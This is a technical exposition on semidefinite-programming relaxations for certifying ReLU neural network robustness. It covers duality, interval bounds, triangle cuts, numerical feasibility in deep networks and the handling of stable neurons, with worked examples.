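- zy − z² is the complementarity equality with multiplier λ = 1, and it is zero.
- ½(1 − z)² and ½(y − z)² are squares. Together they are the remainder R.

So 1 − z ≥ 0. The certificate does not use z ≥ 0 or z ≥ y, whose multipliers are both zero. At y = z = 1, where the output reaches its maximum, every term on the right is zero, as a tight bound requires. The argument for non-negativity depends on the equality, so it fails at y = 0, z = 2, which violates the equality. There, zy − z² is −4 and the other terms are ½, ½ and 2, so both sides equal −1.

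A similar identity gives a bound that depends on y:

(1 + y)/2 − z = ¼(1 − y²) + (zy − z²) + ¼(1 + y − 2z)².

It proves z ≤ (1 + y)/2, which is the earlier limit (P[y] + √P[y²])/2 with P[y²] at its largest value, 1.

### How the two views correspond

Azuma and colleagues show that DeepSDP is the dual of the lifted relaxation, the primal. Each constraint on P in the primal corresponds to one multiplier in the dual, and the multipliers for equality constraints are unrestricted in sign.

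The worked certificate shows how the two are connected. Replace every product in it by the corresponding entry of P:

1 − P[z] = ½(1 − P[y²]) + (P[yz] − P[z²]) + ½P[(1 − z)²] + ½P[(y − z)²],

where P[(1 − z)²] stands for 1 − 2P[z] + P[z²], and likewise for the last term. If P satisfies the relaxation's constraints, the first term is non-negative, the second is zero and the last two are non-negative because P is positive semidefinite. The certificate therefore limits z over the entire relaxation, false points included. It follows that no choice of multipliers can prove a better bound than the relaxation's own optimum. This is *weak duality*. In the example the two sides meet: the largest P[z] in the relaxation is 1, and so is the smallest provable d.

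*Strong duality* means that the primal and dual optimal values are equal. It requires an extra condition, and Ueda and colleagues use the standard one, that both programs are strictly feasible. For the primal, some permitted P must be positive definite, meaning that vᵀPv > 0 for every non-zero v. They found that this tends to fail in deep networks. In their tests with 20 neurons per layer, no permitted P had a smallest eigenvalue numerically above zero once the network had ten or more layers. The primal and dual values may then differ, and solvers become unreliable.

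Weak duality still holds in such cases, which gives the dual a practical advantage. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual constraints give a valid lower bound on the margin, even if they are far from optimal. A solver that stops early on the primal returns a matrix P whose margin may be well above the true minimum, so that margin can't serve as a lower bound.

This also makes it safe to search a smaller set of certificates. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) takes the dual of a related ReLU relaxation, finds that the dense matrix condition takes too much computation to enforce, and requires diagonal dominance instead. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and this guarantees that it is positive semidefinite. The matrix M of the worked certificate,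 with rows (½, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), is diagonally dominant, so the restriction would not weaken the bound here. In general it can weaken the bound, which nevertheless remains valid.

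## How do interval bounds tighten the relaxation?

The semidefinite relaxation lets a ReLU's output rise to (P[y] + √P[y²])/2, so its tightness depends on how tightly the program bounds P[y²]. Interval bounds l ≤ y ≤ u limit this quantity. They also determine the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so we can compare the two relaxations over the same interval. For a single neuron, the triangle is at least as tight, but adding another bound of the same quadratic kind makes the semidefinite relaxation match it.

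### From an interval to a curve

The quadratic form of the interval, (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0, becomes the lifted bound

P[y²] ≤ (l + u)y − lu.

To keep the formulas short, y and z on their own stand for P[y] and P[z] here. Inserting the lifted bound into the upper limit on the output gives a curve:

z ≤ (y + √((l + u)y − lu)) / 2.

The expression under the root equals y² + (y − l)(u − y). The second term is zero at the ends of the interval, where the curve meets the ReLU's graph, and positive in between. Raising l or lowering u makes this term smaller, so a tighter interval lowers the whole curve.

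The triangle's upper line, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), passes through the same two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). The square root of a linear function is concave, so the curve never drops below the line between these points. The two coincide when u = −l, because the root is then constant and both formulas reduce to (y + u)/2. For any other interval around zero, the curve lies strictly above the line between the end points, by at most (l + u)²/(8(u − l)).

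At y = 0, the true output is 0, but the curve allows outputs up to ½√(|l|u), half the geometric mean of |l| and u. The line allows outputs up to |l|u/(|l| + u), half their harmonic mean.

For the interval [−1, 3], the curve is (y + √(2y + 3))/2 and the line is 3(y + 1)/4. At y = 0, the curve gives an upper limit of 0.866 and the line gives 0.75. The gap is largest at y = ½, where the limits are 1.25 and 1.125. Shrinking the interval to [−0.5, 2] lowers the limits at y = 0 to 0.5 for the curve and 0.4 for the line. The table also includes a symmetric interval and the neuron y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, which ranges over [−0.3, 0.7].

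| Interval | Curve at y = 0 | Line at y = 0 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 0.866 | 0.75 | 0.125, at y = 0.5 |
| [−0.5, 2] | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1125, at y = 0.375 |
| [−2, 2] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [−0.3, 0.7] | 0.229 | 0.21 | 0.02, at y = 0.1 |

In these examples, tightening the interval lowers the limit at y = 0 more than replacing the curve with the line does. Going from [−1, 3] to [−0.5, 2] lowers it by more than a third for both the curve and the line, while switching from the curve to the line on [−1, 3] lowers it by 13%.

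### Why the curve lies above the line

Reading P as a table of means and second moments shows why the relaxation has extra room. On [−1, 3] at y = ½, the relaxation reaches its limit of 1.25 with a random y that equals 2 with probability ⅝ and −2, which is outside the interval, with probability ⅜. The mean of y is ½, and the mean of max(0, y) is 2 × ⅝ = 1.25.

The value −2 lies outside the interval, but the lifted bound allows it because it only requires (y + 1)(y − 3) to be at most zero on average. The product is −3 at y = 2 and 5 at y = −2, so its average with these probabilities is zero. The triangle allows only mixtures of points on the graph between −1 and 3, so it excludes this pair of outcomes.

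Both outcomes have size 2, which is less than the interval's longer side (3) but more than its shorter side (1). To exclude them, we need a constraint that limits each side separately.

### Recovering the triangle line

The positive part z and the negative part v = z − y provide this. If l ≤ y ≤ u, then z lies between 0 and u, and v lies between 0 and −l. Written as quadratic constraints, these bounds are

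z² ≤ uz and v² ≤ −lv.

Both constraints become linear after lifting, since P[v²] = P[z²] − 2P[yz] + P[y²]. The second constraint excludes the false point on [−1, 3]. At that point, v is 0 or 2, the mean of v is 0.75 and the mean of v² is 1.5, but the constraint requires the mean of v² to be no larger than the mean of v.

To see that the two bounds always give back the triangle line, let λ = u/(u − l), so that the line is z ≤ λ(y − l). The proof uses the fact that the mean of (z − λ(y − l))² cannot be negative when P is positive semidefinite. Let

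w = z/u + v/|l|.

A short calculation gives z − λ(y − l) = −(1 − w)|l|u/(u − l). The triangle line is therefore the same as w ≤ 1, and the mean of (1 − w)² is non-negative. Now use the identity

1 − w = (1 − w)² + (uz − z²)/u² + (|l|v − v²)/l² − 2zv/(|l|u).

After lifting, the first term on the right is non-negative by positive semidefiniteness, the next two are non-negative by the bounds on z and v, and the last is zero by the complementarity equality zv = 0. So 1 − w ≥ 0.

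A program that already contains the lifted bound on y needs only one of the two bounds on the parts. Which one depends on the longer side of the interval. Write B for (l + u)y − lu − y², which the bound on y makes non-negative. With zv = 0, the following identities hold:

- If u ≤ −l, use (1 + u/|l|)(1 − w) = (1 − w)² + (1/u² − 1/l²)(uz − z²) + B/l².
- If u ≥ −l, use (1 + |l|/u)(1 − w) = (1 − w)² + (1/l² − 1/u²)(|l|v − v²) + B/u².

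In each case the coefficients on the right are non-negative, so w ≤ 1 again. The extra bound must apply to the part with the shorter range, which is z if u ≤ −l and v if u ≥ −l. On [−1, 3], bounding z does not exclude the false point, because P[z²] = 2.5 there, which is below the limit of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75.

The two bounds on the parts also make the bound on y redundant, because when zv = 0, B is the sum of three non-negative terms: uz − z², |l|v − v² and |l|u(1 − w).

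### Which variables do published programs bound?

An interval can bound an input, a pre-activation or a post-activation, and papers do not always distinguish them. Raghunathan and colleagues impose the lifted bound on the inputs and on the post-activations that feed another layer of ReLUs. The last hidden layer has no lifted bound, so a network with one hidden layer has lifted bounds only on its inputs.

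*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) uses separate symbols for the hidden layers' post-activation bounds, which enter the lifted constraint, and their pre-activation bounds, which enter the triangle line. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) calls its bounds pre-activation bounds but applies the lifted constraint to post-activations.

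| Program | Lifted bound on hidden neurons | Triangle line |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | post-activations, except the last hidden layer | no |
| Batten and colleagues | post-activations, except the last hidden layer | yes |
| Ueda and colleagues | post-activations, except the last hidden layer | no |
| Boyer and colleagues | post-activations, with pre-activation limits | yes |

Using a neuron's pre-activation interval to bound its output is sound if the neuron is unstable, but it loosens the relaxation. For a neuron on [−1, 3], the output lies in [0, 3]. At z = 0.5, the interval [0, 3] gives P[z²] ≤ 1.5, while [−1, 3] gives only P[z²] ≤ 4. If the upper limit u is negative, the substitution is unsound because the interval excludes the true output, 0. Raghunathan and colleagues' printed interval recursion omits the step that replaces negative limits with zero, so anyone who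 implements it should add that step. Boyer and colleagues avoid the unsound case by removing neurons that are always off.

None of the first three programs bounds pre-activations with a lifted constraint, but all three imply such a bound. The constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0 is the same as (x − c)² ≤ r², where c is the centre of the interval and r is half its width. In the geometric picture of the moment matrix, this means the tip of the vector **x** lies within distance r of the point c**e**.

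The vector for a pre-activation is a weighted sum of such vectors plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, its tip lies within Σₖ|wₖ|rₖ of its centre, and this sum is the half-width that interval arithmetic computes. The lifted bound on y with interval-arithmetic limits therefore follows from the lifted bounds on the previous layer, so adding it does not tighten the relaxation.

For y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, the input bounds alone give the curve for [−0.3, 0.7]. A separate constraint on y helps only if its bounds are tighter than those from one step of interval arithmetic.

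### The triangle line as an explicit cut

The simplest way to make the semidefinite relaxation as tight as the triangle on every neuron is to add the triangle's line to it. It is already linear in y and z, so it becomes a linear constraint on P without any new products:

P[z] ≤ u(P[y] − l)/(u − l),

where P[y] is the weighted sum of the previous layer's entries plus the bias.

Batten and colleagues introduced this cut because the original semidefinite program can give a worse bound than the linear program. They illustrate this with a neuron on [−4, 1], where the curve allows an output of 1 at y = 0 and the line allows only 0.8. The curve compares even worse on intervals that do not contain zero, because the line is exact there.

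With the cut, the semidefinite bound on the smallest margin is at least as high as the bounds from the linear program and from the original semidefinite program. Adding a constraint cannot lower a minimum, so the new bound is no lower than the original semidefinite one. It is also no lower than the linear one, because the single-variable entries of any permitted matrix P satisfy every constraint of the linear program and give the same margin.

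The cut tightens the relaxation most for neurons with u > −l, where a bound on z does not recover the line, and in the last hidden layer, where the outputs have no lifted bound. It also lets the program use pre-activation bounds computed elsewhere, which may be much tighter than those implied by its own constraints. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, later multiplied such linear inequalities together to obtain further cuts.

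### Where the bounds come from

All these constraints accept any valid l and u, so the source of the bounds is a separate choice. A small example shows how much depends on it. Let z₁ and z₂ be the outputs of two neurons with pre-activations y and 2y, where −0.3 ≤ y ≤ 0.7, and let a neuron in the next layer have the pre-activation

q = z₂ − z₁.

Since z₂ = 2z₁, the true range of q is [0, 0.7].

*Interval arithmetic* treats z₁ and z₂ as independent. It combines the range [0, 1.4] for z₂ with [0, 0.7] for z₁ and obtains [−0.7, 1.4].

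*Linear bound propagation* encloses each ReLU between two lines and substitutes them into q. For the lower bound, it uses z₂ ≥ 2αy with slope α = 0.35 and the triangle line z₁ ≤ 0.7(y + 0.3). This gives

q ≥ 0.7y − 0.7y − 0.21 = −0.21.

The terms in y cancel. For the upper bound, z₂ ≤ 1.4y + 0.42 and z₁ ≥ y give q ≤ 0.4y + 0.42, which is at most 0.7. In a deeper network the substitution continues back to the inputs, and the signs of the resulting coefficients determine the extreme value over the box.

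*Optimisation per neuron* minimises and maximises q over a description of the earlier layers. With triangles, this means solving two linear programs, which here give the same [−0.21, 0.7]. The exact description gives the true range of q.

| Source | Interval for q | Curve at q = 0 | Line at q = 0 | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.7, 1.4] | 0.495 | 0.467 | one pass for all neurons |
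| Linear bound propagation | [−0.21, 0.7] | 0.192 | 0.162 | one backward pass for each bound |
| Exact optimisation | [0, 0.7] | 0 | 0 | two hard problems per neuron |

The better interval reduces the possible error at q = 0 by more than 60%, whichever relaxation we use. Loose intervals in one layer also loosen those in the next, because the lines in linear bound propagation depend on the pre-activation intervals of earlier layers, as Li and colleagues point out.

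Computing exact bounds for every neuron by optimisation is rarely practical. Ueda and colleagues note that even finding all neurons that are always off is almost as hard as solving the original verification problem. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues found interval arithmetic sufficient for good certificates, though they expected tighter bounds to help. Recent semidefinite verifiers mostly get their bounds from linear bound propagation. Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes α, and Boyer and colleagues use α,β-CROWN. *SDP-CROWN*, by Chiu and colleagues, instead uses semidefinite programming to improve the bounds that propagation computes.

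### Tighter local bounds since 2025

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the computation required, since a network often has several orders of magnitude more hidden neurons than outputs. On a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds for each case in the search.

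This method tightens the bounds using information the search already produces. If the current case assumes a neuron is off, its pre-activation must be at most zero, which gives a linear inequality on the inputs. The requirement being verified gives another inequality, because the verifier only needs to consider inputs that might violate it. For neurons beyond the first layer, linear bound propagation supplies a valid linear version of the inequality.

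Suppose the neuron y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2 is off, so 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 0.2. The original box has x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Since x₂ is at most 0.3, x₁ can be at most 0.55, and since x₁ is at least 0.4, x₂ must be at least 0.2. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box in this way and then evaluates the stored linear bounds again over the smaller box. For a neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂, the upper bound falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

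*Complete clipping* uses the inequality directly, maximising x₁ − x₂ over the part of the box where 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 0.2. The maximum is 0.25, at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.3. With a single inequality, the dual has one multiplier, so sorting the points where the dual objective changes slope gives the exact maximum. With several inequalities, the method improves one multiplier at a time, which still yields a valid bound.

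On the network above, relaxed clipping takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10. In a separate comparison, the solver for complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while the linear-programming solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even with a limit of ten iterations. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007. On some problems, clipping reduced the number of cases in the search by 96%.

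Zhou and colleagues tested this with linear relaxations. A semidefinite program could use the same intervals, as long as it applies bounds derived from a case split only within that case.

Khalife and colleagues fit quadratic constraints to the range a neuron can reach. The constraints z² ≤ uz and v² ≤ −lv are examples constructed by hand, since they hold on [l, u] and fail outside it.

Combining tighter bounds on pre-activations and post-activations with constraints that couple several neurons reportedly gave less conservative results in numerical examples on ReLU networks.

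### What happens without hidden-layer bounds?

The relaxation stays finite with bounds on the inputs alone, so bounds on the hidden neurons are optional. But when Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, the relaxation failed to certify more than 90% of the test examples.

They report this in a brief remark that does not name the network. It must be their four-layer one, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, because the other two have only one hidden layer and so no such constraints to remove. With the constraints in place, the method failed to certify 18% of 1,000 handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and an attack succeeded on 9%. The bounds came from interval arithmetic, so even crude bounds accounted for most of the method's usefulness on this network.

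### The case against hidden-layer bounds

Ueda and colleagues argue the opposite. In their view, these constraints were carried over to semidefinite verifiers from linear programs, which need l and u to define the triangle. They argue that the constraints do more harm than good in deep networks because they cause numerical problems related to *strict feasibility*.

Strict feasibility, which requires some permitted P to be positive definite, tends to fail in deep networks. Ueda and colleagues call this *interior-point vanishing*. Interior-point solvers move through the interior of the permitted set, so they can fail or return a wrong optimum when that interior is empty.

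A small upper bound on a neuron's output makes the smallest eigenvalue of P small, because that eigenvalue is at most the smallest diagonal entry. If the output is at most u, then P[z²] ≤ uP[z]. Together with P[z]² ≤ P[z²], this gives P[z²] ≤ u². So if u = 0.001, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 10⁻⁶. If u = 0, it is zero and strict feasibility fails. Ueda and colleagues remove neurons they can prove are always off, but a neuron that is always off without a proof has a similar effect.

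A neuron's P[z²] is also small when its bias and incoming weights are all small, even without an explicit bound on its output.

The loss is gradual as layers are added. In their tests with 20 neurons per layer, 5 × 5 pixel images and 512-bit arithmetic, the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue of P averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ for eight, and reached zero at ten. Networks from earlier verification papers, with 100 neurons per layer and two to nine layers, also had values at or near zero, regardless of how they were trained.

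In a second experiment, they compared several programs on 50 problems per depth, using full-size images and ordinary precision. The table gives the share of problems that the solver finished, meaning that the primal and dual values differed by less than 10⁻⁶.

| Layers | Program of Raghunathan and colleagues | Program of Batten and colleagues | Hidden-layer bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
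| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Other remedies worked less well. Allowing an error of 0.01 in the complementarity equality solved every problem with up to ten layers but only 24% of those with sixteen, and it noticeably loosened the bound. Rescaling the matrix or the network's weights solved only 8% of the ten-layer problems.

According to Ueda and colleagues, removing the hidden-layer bounds loosens the relaxation only slightly. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on solvability. They averaged the loss of tightness only over problems that every method solved. Nearly all of these problems come from networks with at most eight layers, because Batten and colleagues' program solved 2% of problems at ten layers and none at greater depths. They also report the change in the optimal value, not the number of images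 certified.

Removing the bounds does not restore strict feasibility at every depth either. In another test without them, the smallest eigenvalue was about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers and again indistinguishable from zero at twelve.

### Weighing the two results

Ueda and colleagues show that a solver finishes more often without the bounds, but Raghunathan and colleagues found that the solution it returns can then be useless. Differences in network width probably explain part of the disagreement about tightness. Without hidden-layer bounds, the guaranteed limit on P[z²] grows with the sum of the squared incoming weights and with the number of neurons in the previous layer. A network with 20 neurons per layer may therefore lose much less tightness than one with 200, but neither group varied the width to check.

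For networks of moderate depth, the ablation is better evidence on whether to keep the bounds, and later results support keeping them. Boyer and colleagues reran Batten and colleagues' program, with lifted bounds and triangle lines, on a nine-layer network with 100 neurons per layer. It certified 41 of 96 correctly classified images. However, they used the solver MOSEK, which Ueda and colleagues had rejected for their study because it can accept small violations of the constraints. The result therefore does not rule out that the program's feasible set has almost no interior.

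For deeper networks, a program that the solver can finish is more useful than a tighter one that it cannot. In the dual, each hidden-layer bound adds one non-negative multiplier, and setting that multiplier to zero gives back the program without the bound. The extra constraints therefore never worsen the best provable margin, and their only drawback is that they make it numerically harder to compute. A verifier can run both versions, check the multipliers from each, and keep the better margin bound.

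## What changes when a neuron is known to be always on or always off?

If the interval bounds show that a neuron's pre-activation cannot change sign, its ReLU is linear over the whole input set and no longer needs a quadratic equality.

| Bounds | Neuron | Exact description |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | stable active (always on) | z = y |
| u ≤ 0 | stable inactive (always off) | z = 0 |
| l < 0 < u | unstable | z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0 |

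In the running example, x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Over this box, the neuron with pre-activation 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2 is unstable. A neuron with pre-activation x₁ + x₂, which ranges over [0.5, 0.9], is always on. A neuron with pre-activation x₂ − x₁, which ranges over [−0.5, −0.1], is always off.

Only unstable neurons contribute to the number of on/off patterns. If no neurons are unstable, the margin is a single linear function of the input, and its minimum over the box follows from the signs of its coefficients.

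### The general relaxation does not find this by itself

If a program gives every neuron the same lifted constraints, including those known to be always on or always off, the upper limit on each neuron's output is the curve from the previous section, z ≤ (y + √((l + u)y − lu))/2.

- On [1, 3] at y = 2, the limit is (2 + √5)/2 = 2.118, although the true output is 2.
- On [−3, −1] at y = −2, the limit is (−2 + √5)/2 = 0.118, although the true output is 0.

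In terms of means and second moments, the false point on [1, 3] corresponds to a random y with mean 2 that equals 2.236 with probability 0.947 and −2.236 otherwise. The value −2.236 is far outside the interval and switches the neuron off, but the lifted interval constraint does not exclude it because the constraint only has to hold on average.

For a stable neuron whose interval has centre c and half-width r, the largest error on the interval is r²/(4|c|). This is 0.125 for [1, 3], 0.25 for [0, 2] and 0.025 for [9, 11], so the error is largest for neurons that are only just stable.

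The upper line of the triangle relaxation removes this error. For l ≥ 0, the line passes through (l, l) and (u, u), so the constraint is z ≤ y, which with z ≥ y gives z = y. For u ≤ 0, the constraint is z ≤ 0. Boyer and colleagues write the line with a slope that is 1 for always-on neurons, 0 for always-off neurons and between 0 and 1 for unstable ones, so one formula covers all three cases.

### Why a linear equation is weaker than a substitution

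We can impose z = y either by adding the linear equation P[z] = P[y] or by replacing z with y wherever it occurs, including in products. The exact problem is the same either way, but the relaxations differ.

The linear equation only makes the mean of z − y zero. Substitution makes z and y the same variable, so that P[z²], P[yz] and P[y²] are all equal. With the linear equation and the complementarity equality P[z²] = P[yz], the mean square of the difference is

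P[(z − y)²] = P[y²] − P[z²],

and nothing forces this to be zero. For example, let y be 1 or 3 with equal probability and let z always be 2. Both means are 2, and the mean of z(z − y) is zero, so the program accepts the pair. But P[z²] and P[yz] are 4, while P[y²] is 5.

This does no harm if z enters only the margin, which depends on z's mean, but it can in the next layer. Suppose two always-on neurons both receive y, and a third neuron receives the difference of their outputs, q = z₁ − z₂. Both q and the third neuron's output z₃ are then truly always 0. With only the linear equations, the relaxation allows z₁ = 2 and z₂ = y, which makes q either 1 or −1. Then P[q] = 0 and P[q²] = 1, and P[z₃] can be as large as ½. Substituting y for both z₁ and z₂ gives q = y − y = 0 and z₃ = 0. Trained networks rarely contain duplicate neurons, but the same looseness can appear wherever a later neuron combines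 always-on neurons with shared inputs.

An always-off neuron has the same problem. Let y be −1 or −3 with equal probability and let z = y + 2. The mean of z is 0, as the linear equation requires, and the complementarity equality holds because P[z²] and P[yz] are both 1. If the next layer receives z, its output can again reach ½ instead of 0. Substituting 0 for z removes every product that contains it.

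We could instead keep the variable z and add a constraint on a square, P[(z − y)²] = 0 for an always-on neuron or P[z²] = 0 for an always-off one. Because P is positive semidefinite, P[dt]² ≤ P[d²]P[t²] for any two quantities d and t, so every other product involving z also takes the value it would have after substitution. The bound is as good as after substitution, but no permitted P is positive definite, so strict feasibility is lost. Substitution avoids this loss and makes the matrix smaller.

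### Freed multipliers in DeepSDP

In DeepSDP's certificates, the multiplier ν for the constraint z − y ≥ 0 must normally be non-negative. If the neuron is always on, z − y is zero, so ν may have either sign.

The gain is easy to see on [1, 3], if we ask how far z can exceed y. With ν ≥ 0, the best provable answer is ⅛, from the identity

⅛ − (z − y) = ⅛(y − 1)(3 − y) + ½(zy − z²) + ⅛(y + 2 − 2z)².

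With ν = −1, the constraint itself proves z − y ≤ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues also change the quadratic equation. An unstable ReLU lies on the boundary of the sector [0, 1], whereas an always-on one lies in the sector [1, 1] and an always-off one in [0, 0]. The full rule, with η as the multiplier of z ≥ 0 and λ as that of the quadratic equation, is:

| Neuron | Quadratic equation (λ of any sign) | η, for z ≥ 0 | ν, for z ≥ y |
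|---|---|---|---|
| always on | (z − y)² = 0 | η ≥ 0 | any sign |
| always off | z² = 0 | any sign | ν ≥ 0 |
| unstable | z(z − y) = 0 | η ≥ 0 | ν ≥ 0 |

The method also has optional constraints on pairs of neurons, which require the line through any two points on the ReLU's graph to have a slope between 0 and 1. If both neurons are always on (slope 1) or both are always off (slope 0), this inequality also becomes an equation, so its multiplier may take either sign.

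The printed matrix for this rule omits λ from the entries for the squared outputs, but the proof includes it. An implementation should follow the proof, because the printed matrix would give a false constraint for an unstable neuron when λ is negative.

The squared equations make DeepSDP's rule stronger than freeing ν and η alone. They correspond to P[(z − y)²] = 0 and P[z²] = 0, so in principle the rule is as tight as substitution. The multipliers may have to become very large, however. In the example with q = z₁ − z₂, a multiplier of −M on each squared equation gives

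1/(2M) − z₃ = M(z₃q − z₃²) − M(z₁ − y)² − M(z₂ − y)² + (M/2)[(z₃ − 1/M)² + (z₃ − q)² + (z₁ + z₂ − 2y)²].

For true values, the first three terms on the right are zero and the rest is a sum of squares, so z₃ ≤ 1/(2M). This bound approaches the true value 0 as M grows, but does not equal 0 for any finite M. After substitution, the bound is 0 without any multipliers.

### Removing neurons from a network with one hidden layer

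We can delete stable neurons from the program by substitution. An always-off neuron contributes nothing to the next layer, so we can remove its variable and its row and column of P. For an always-on neuron, we replace its output with the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias.

With one hidden layer, this reduction is exact and introduces no new kinds of product. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* multiplies the always-on neurons' incoming weights by their outgoing weights, which gives a direct linear connection from the input to the output. Only unstable neurons keep their quadratic equalities.

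Take the three neurons from the start of this section, and let z₁ be the output of the unstable one, z₂ of the always-on one and z₃ of the always-off one. Suppose the margin is 0.3 + 2z₂ + 5z₃ − z₁. Since z₂ = x₁ + x₂ and z₃ = 0, it becomes

0.3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₁.

The vector of variables shrinks from (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, z₃) to (1, x₁, x₂, z₁), and P from six rows to four.

The same idea works for a leaky ReLU, which also has two linear pieces. But its output for negative inputs is a small multiple of y, so an always-off neuron has to be replaced by that multiple instead of being dropped.

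### Products between distant layers

In a deeper network, an always-on neuron also appears in the equalities of the next layer. Add a neuron in the second hidden layer with pre-activation z₁ − z₂ and output z₄. Its complementarity equality is

z₄² = z₄z₁ − z₄z₂,

and after substituting x₁ + x₂ for z₂ it becomes

z₄² = z₄z₁ − z₄x₁ − z₄x₂.

The last two products connect the second hidden layer directly to the input. If several consecutive layers contain always-on neurons, repeated substitution can connect layers that are much further apart.

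A single matrix P that covers the whole network contains these products, so substitution does not loosen the relaxation. To save time, Boyer and colleagues use a separate, smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, and none of these matrices contains z₄x₁. They therefore replace each missing product with linear bounds known as *McCormick inequalities*.

These follow from the interval bounds alone. If x lies between l and u and z lies between 0 and U, then x − l, u − x, z and U − z are all non-negative, and multiplying them in pairs gives two lower and two upper bounds on the product:

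- xz ≥ lz and xz ≥ uz + Ux − uU,
- xz ≤ uz and xz ≤ lz + Ux − lU.

(The preprint by Boyer and colleagues prints these bounds with "lower" and "upper" exchanged.)

In the example, z₄ is between 0 and 0.2, because z₁ is at most 0.7 and z₂ is at least 0.5. At x₁ = 0.5 and z₄ = 0.1, the product x₁z₄ is 0.05, but the inequalities allow anything from 0.04 to 0.06. In general, the error is largest when both variables are at the midpoints of their intervals, where it is a quarter of the product of the intervals' widths.

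Each neuron's equality can contain many such products, and any combination of their bounds gives a valid inequality. The number of combinations doubles with each product, so Boyer and colleagues choose just four inequalities per neuron, two in each direction.

### What the bounds cost in tightness

Replacing an equality by inequalities leaves some slack, and even a small slack can matter. Suppose the program only guarantees P[z²] − P[yz] ≤ δ. The argument that gave the earlier limit on the output now gives

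P[z] ≤ (P[y] + √(P[y²] + 4δ))/2.

When P[y] and P[y²] are both zero, the limit is √δ, so a slack of δ = 0.01 lets the output rise from 0 to 0.1, though other constraints may keep it lower. The errors from different products add up, each multiplied by the weight on its product. Narrower intervals reduce these errors, so Boyer and colleagues expect tighter bounds on the always-on neurons to recover some of the loss.

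### How much the matrices shrink

Suppose two adjacent hidden layers each have 40 always-on and 20 unstable neurons after the always-off ones are removed. Their joint matrix has 1 + 60 + 60 = 121 rows and 14,641 entries. Removing the always-on neurons as well reduces it to 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 rows and 1,681 entries.

The matrix that joins the input to the first hidden layer shrinks less, because it keeps all its input variables. For a 28 × 28 image with the same numbers of neurons, it goes from 845 rows to 805. Boyer and colleagues also keep the always-on neurons of the last hidden layer, because these appear in the margin.

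### Time saved and bound lost

Boyer and colleagues measured the effect by removing either only the always-off neurons or all stable neurons from a network with nine layers of 100 neurons. They tested three semidefinite programs: Batten and colleagues' layer-based program, the version with additional cuts by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, and their own, which handles all rival classes at once. They compared the results with the ratio of always-on to unstable neurons, which varies from image to image.

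| Program | Time saved by also removing always-on neurons | Ratio of always-on to unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Batten and colleagues | more than 40% | above 2 |
| Lan and colleagues | more than 50% | any observed ratio |
| Boyer and colleagues | more than 60% | above 1.5 |

The bound on the margin became worse in all three programs, but much less so for images with a high ratio, even though removing more neurons creates more products to approximate. This is probably because these images leave fewer unstable neurons, and only the equalities for unstable neurons become looser. These images may also have narrower intervals, which would make the McCormick inequalities tighter.

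Removing always-on neurons also reduced the number of images certified, most sharply for Boyer and colleagues' own program. They tested that program on only ten images because it takes so long without the removal, and all the results come from one small network. The time savings are large enough to be convincing, but the relation between the ratio and the loss needs to be tested on more networks.

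Removal also becomes more effective inside a branching search, which makes neurons stable by splitting the problem into cases.

### How the input radius affects stability

A neuron in the first hidden layer is stable exactly when the absolute value of its pre-activation at the centre of the box is at least ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The pre-activation 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2 is 0.2 at the centre, and the absolute weights sum to 5, so this neuron is always on for ε up to 0.04 and unstable for the ε = 0.1 used so far.

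Shrinking the input box can never make a stable neuron unstable. In deeper layers, this is still true of each neuron's actual range, but a verifier only has bounds on that range. If the bounds are loose, the verifier treats some neurons that never switch as unstable, so the reported share of unstable neurons depends on how the bounds were computed.

### How training affects stability

Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2018 that, on a typical input, about 20% of the hidden neurons switched in a digit classifier trained with a linear relaxation, but 75% switched in one trained with a bound on the gradient. Each network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. With 784 pixels, removing all stable neurons would shrink the matrix P from 1,285 rows to 885 for the first network and 1,160 for the second.

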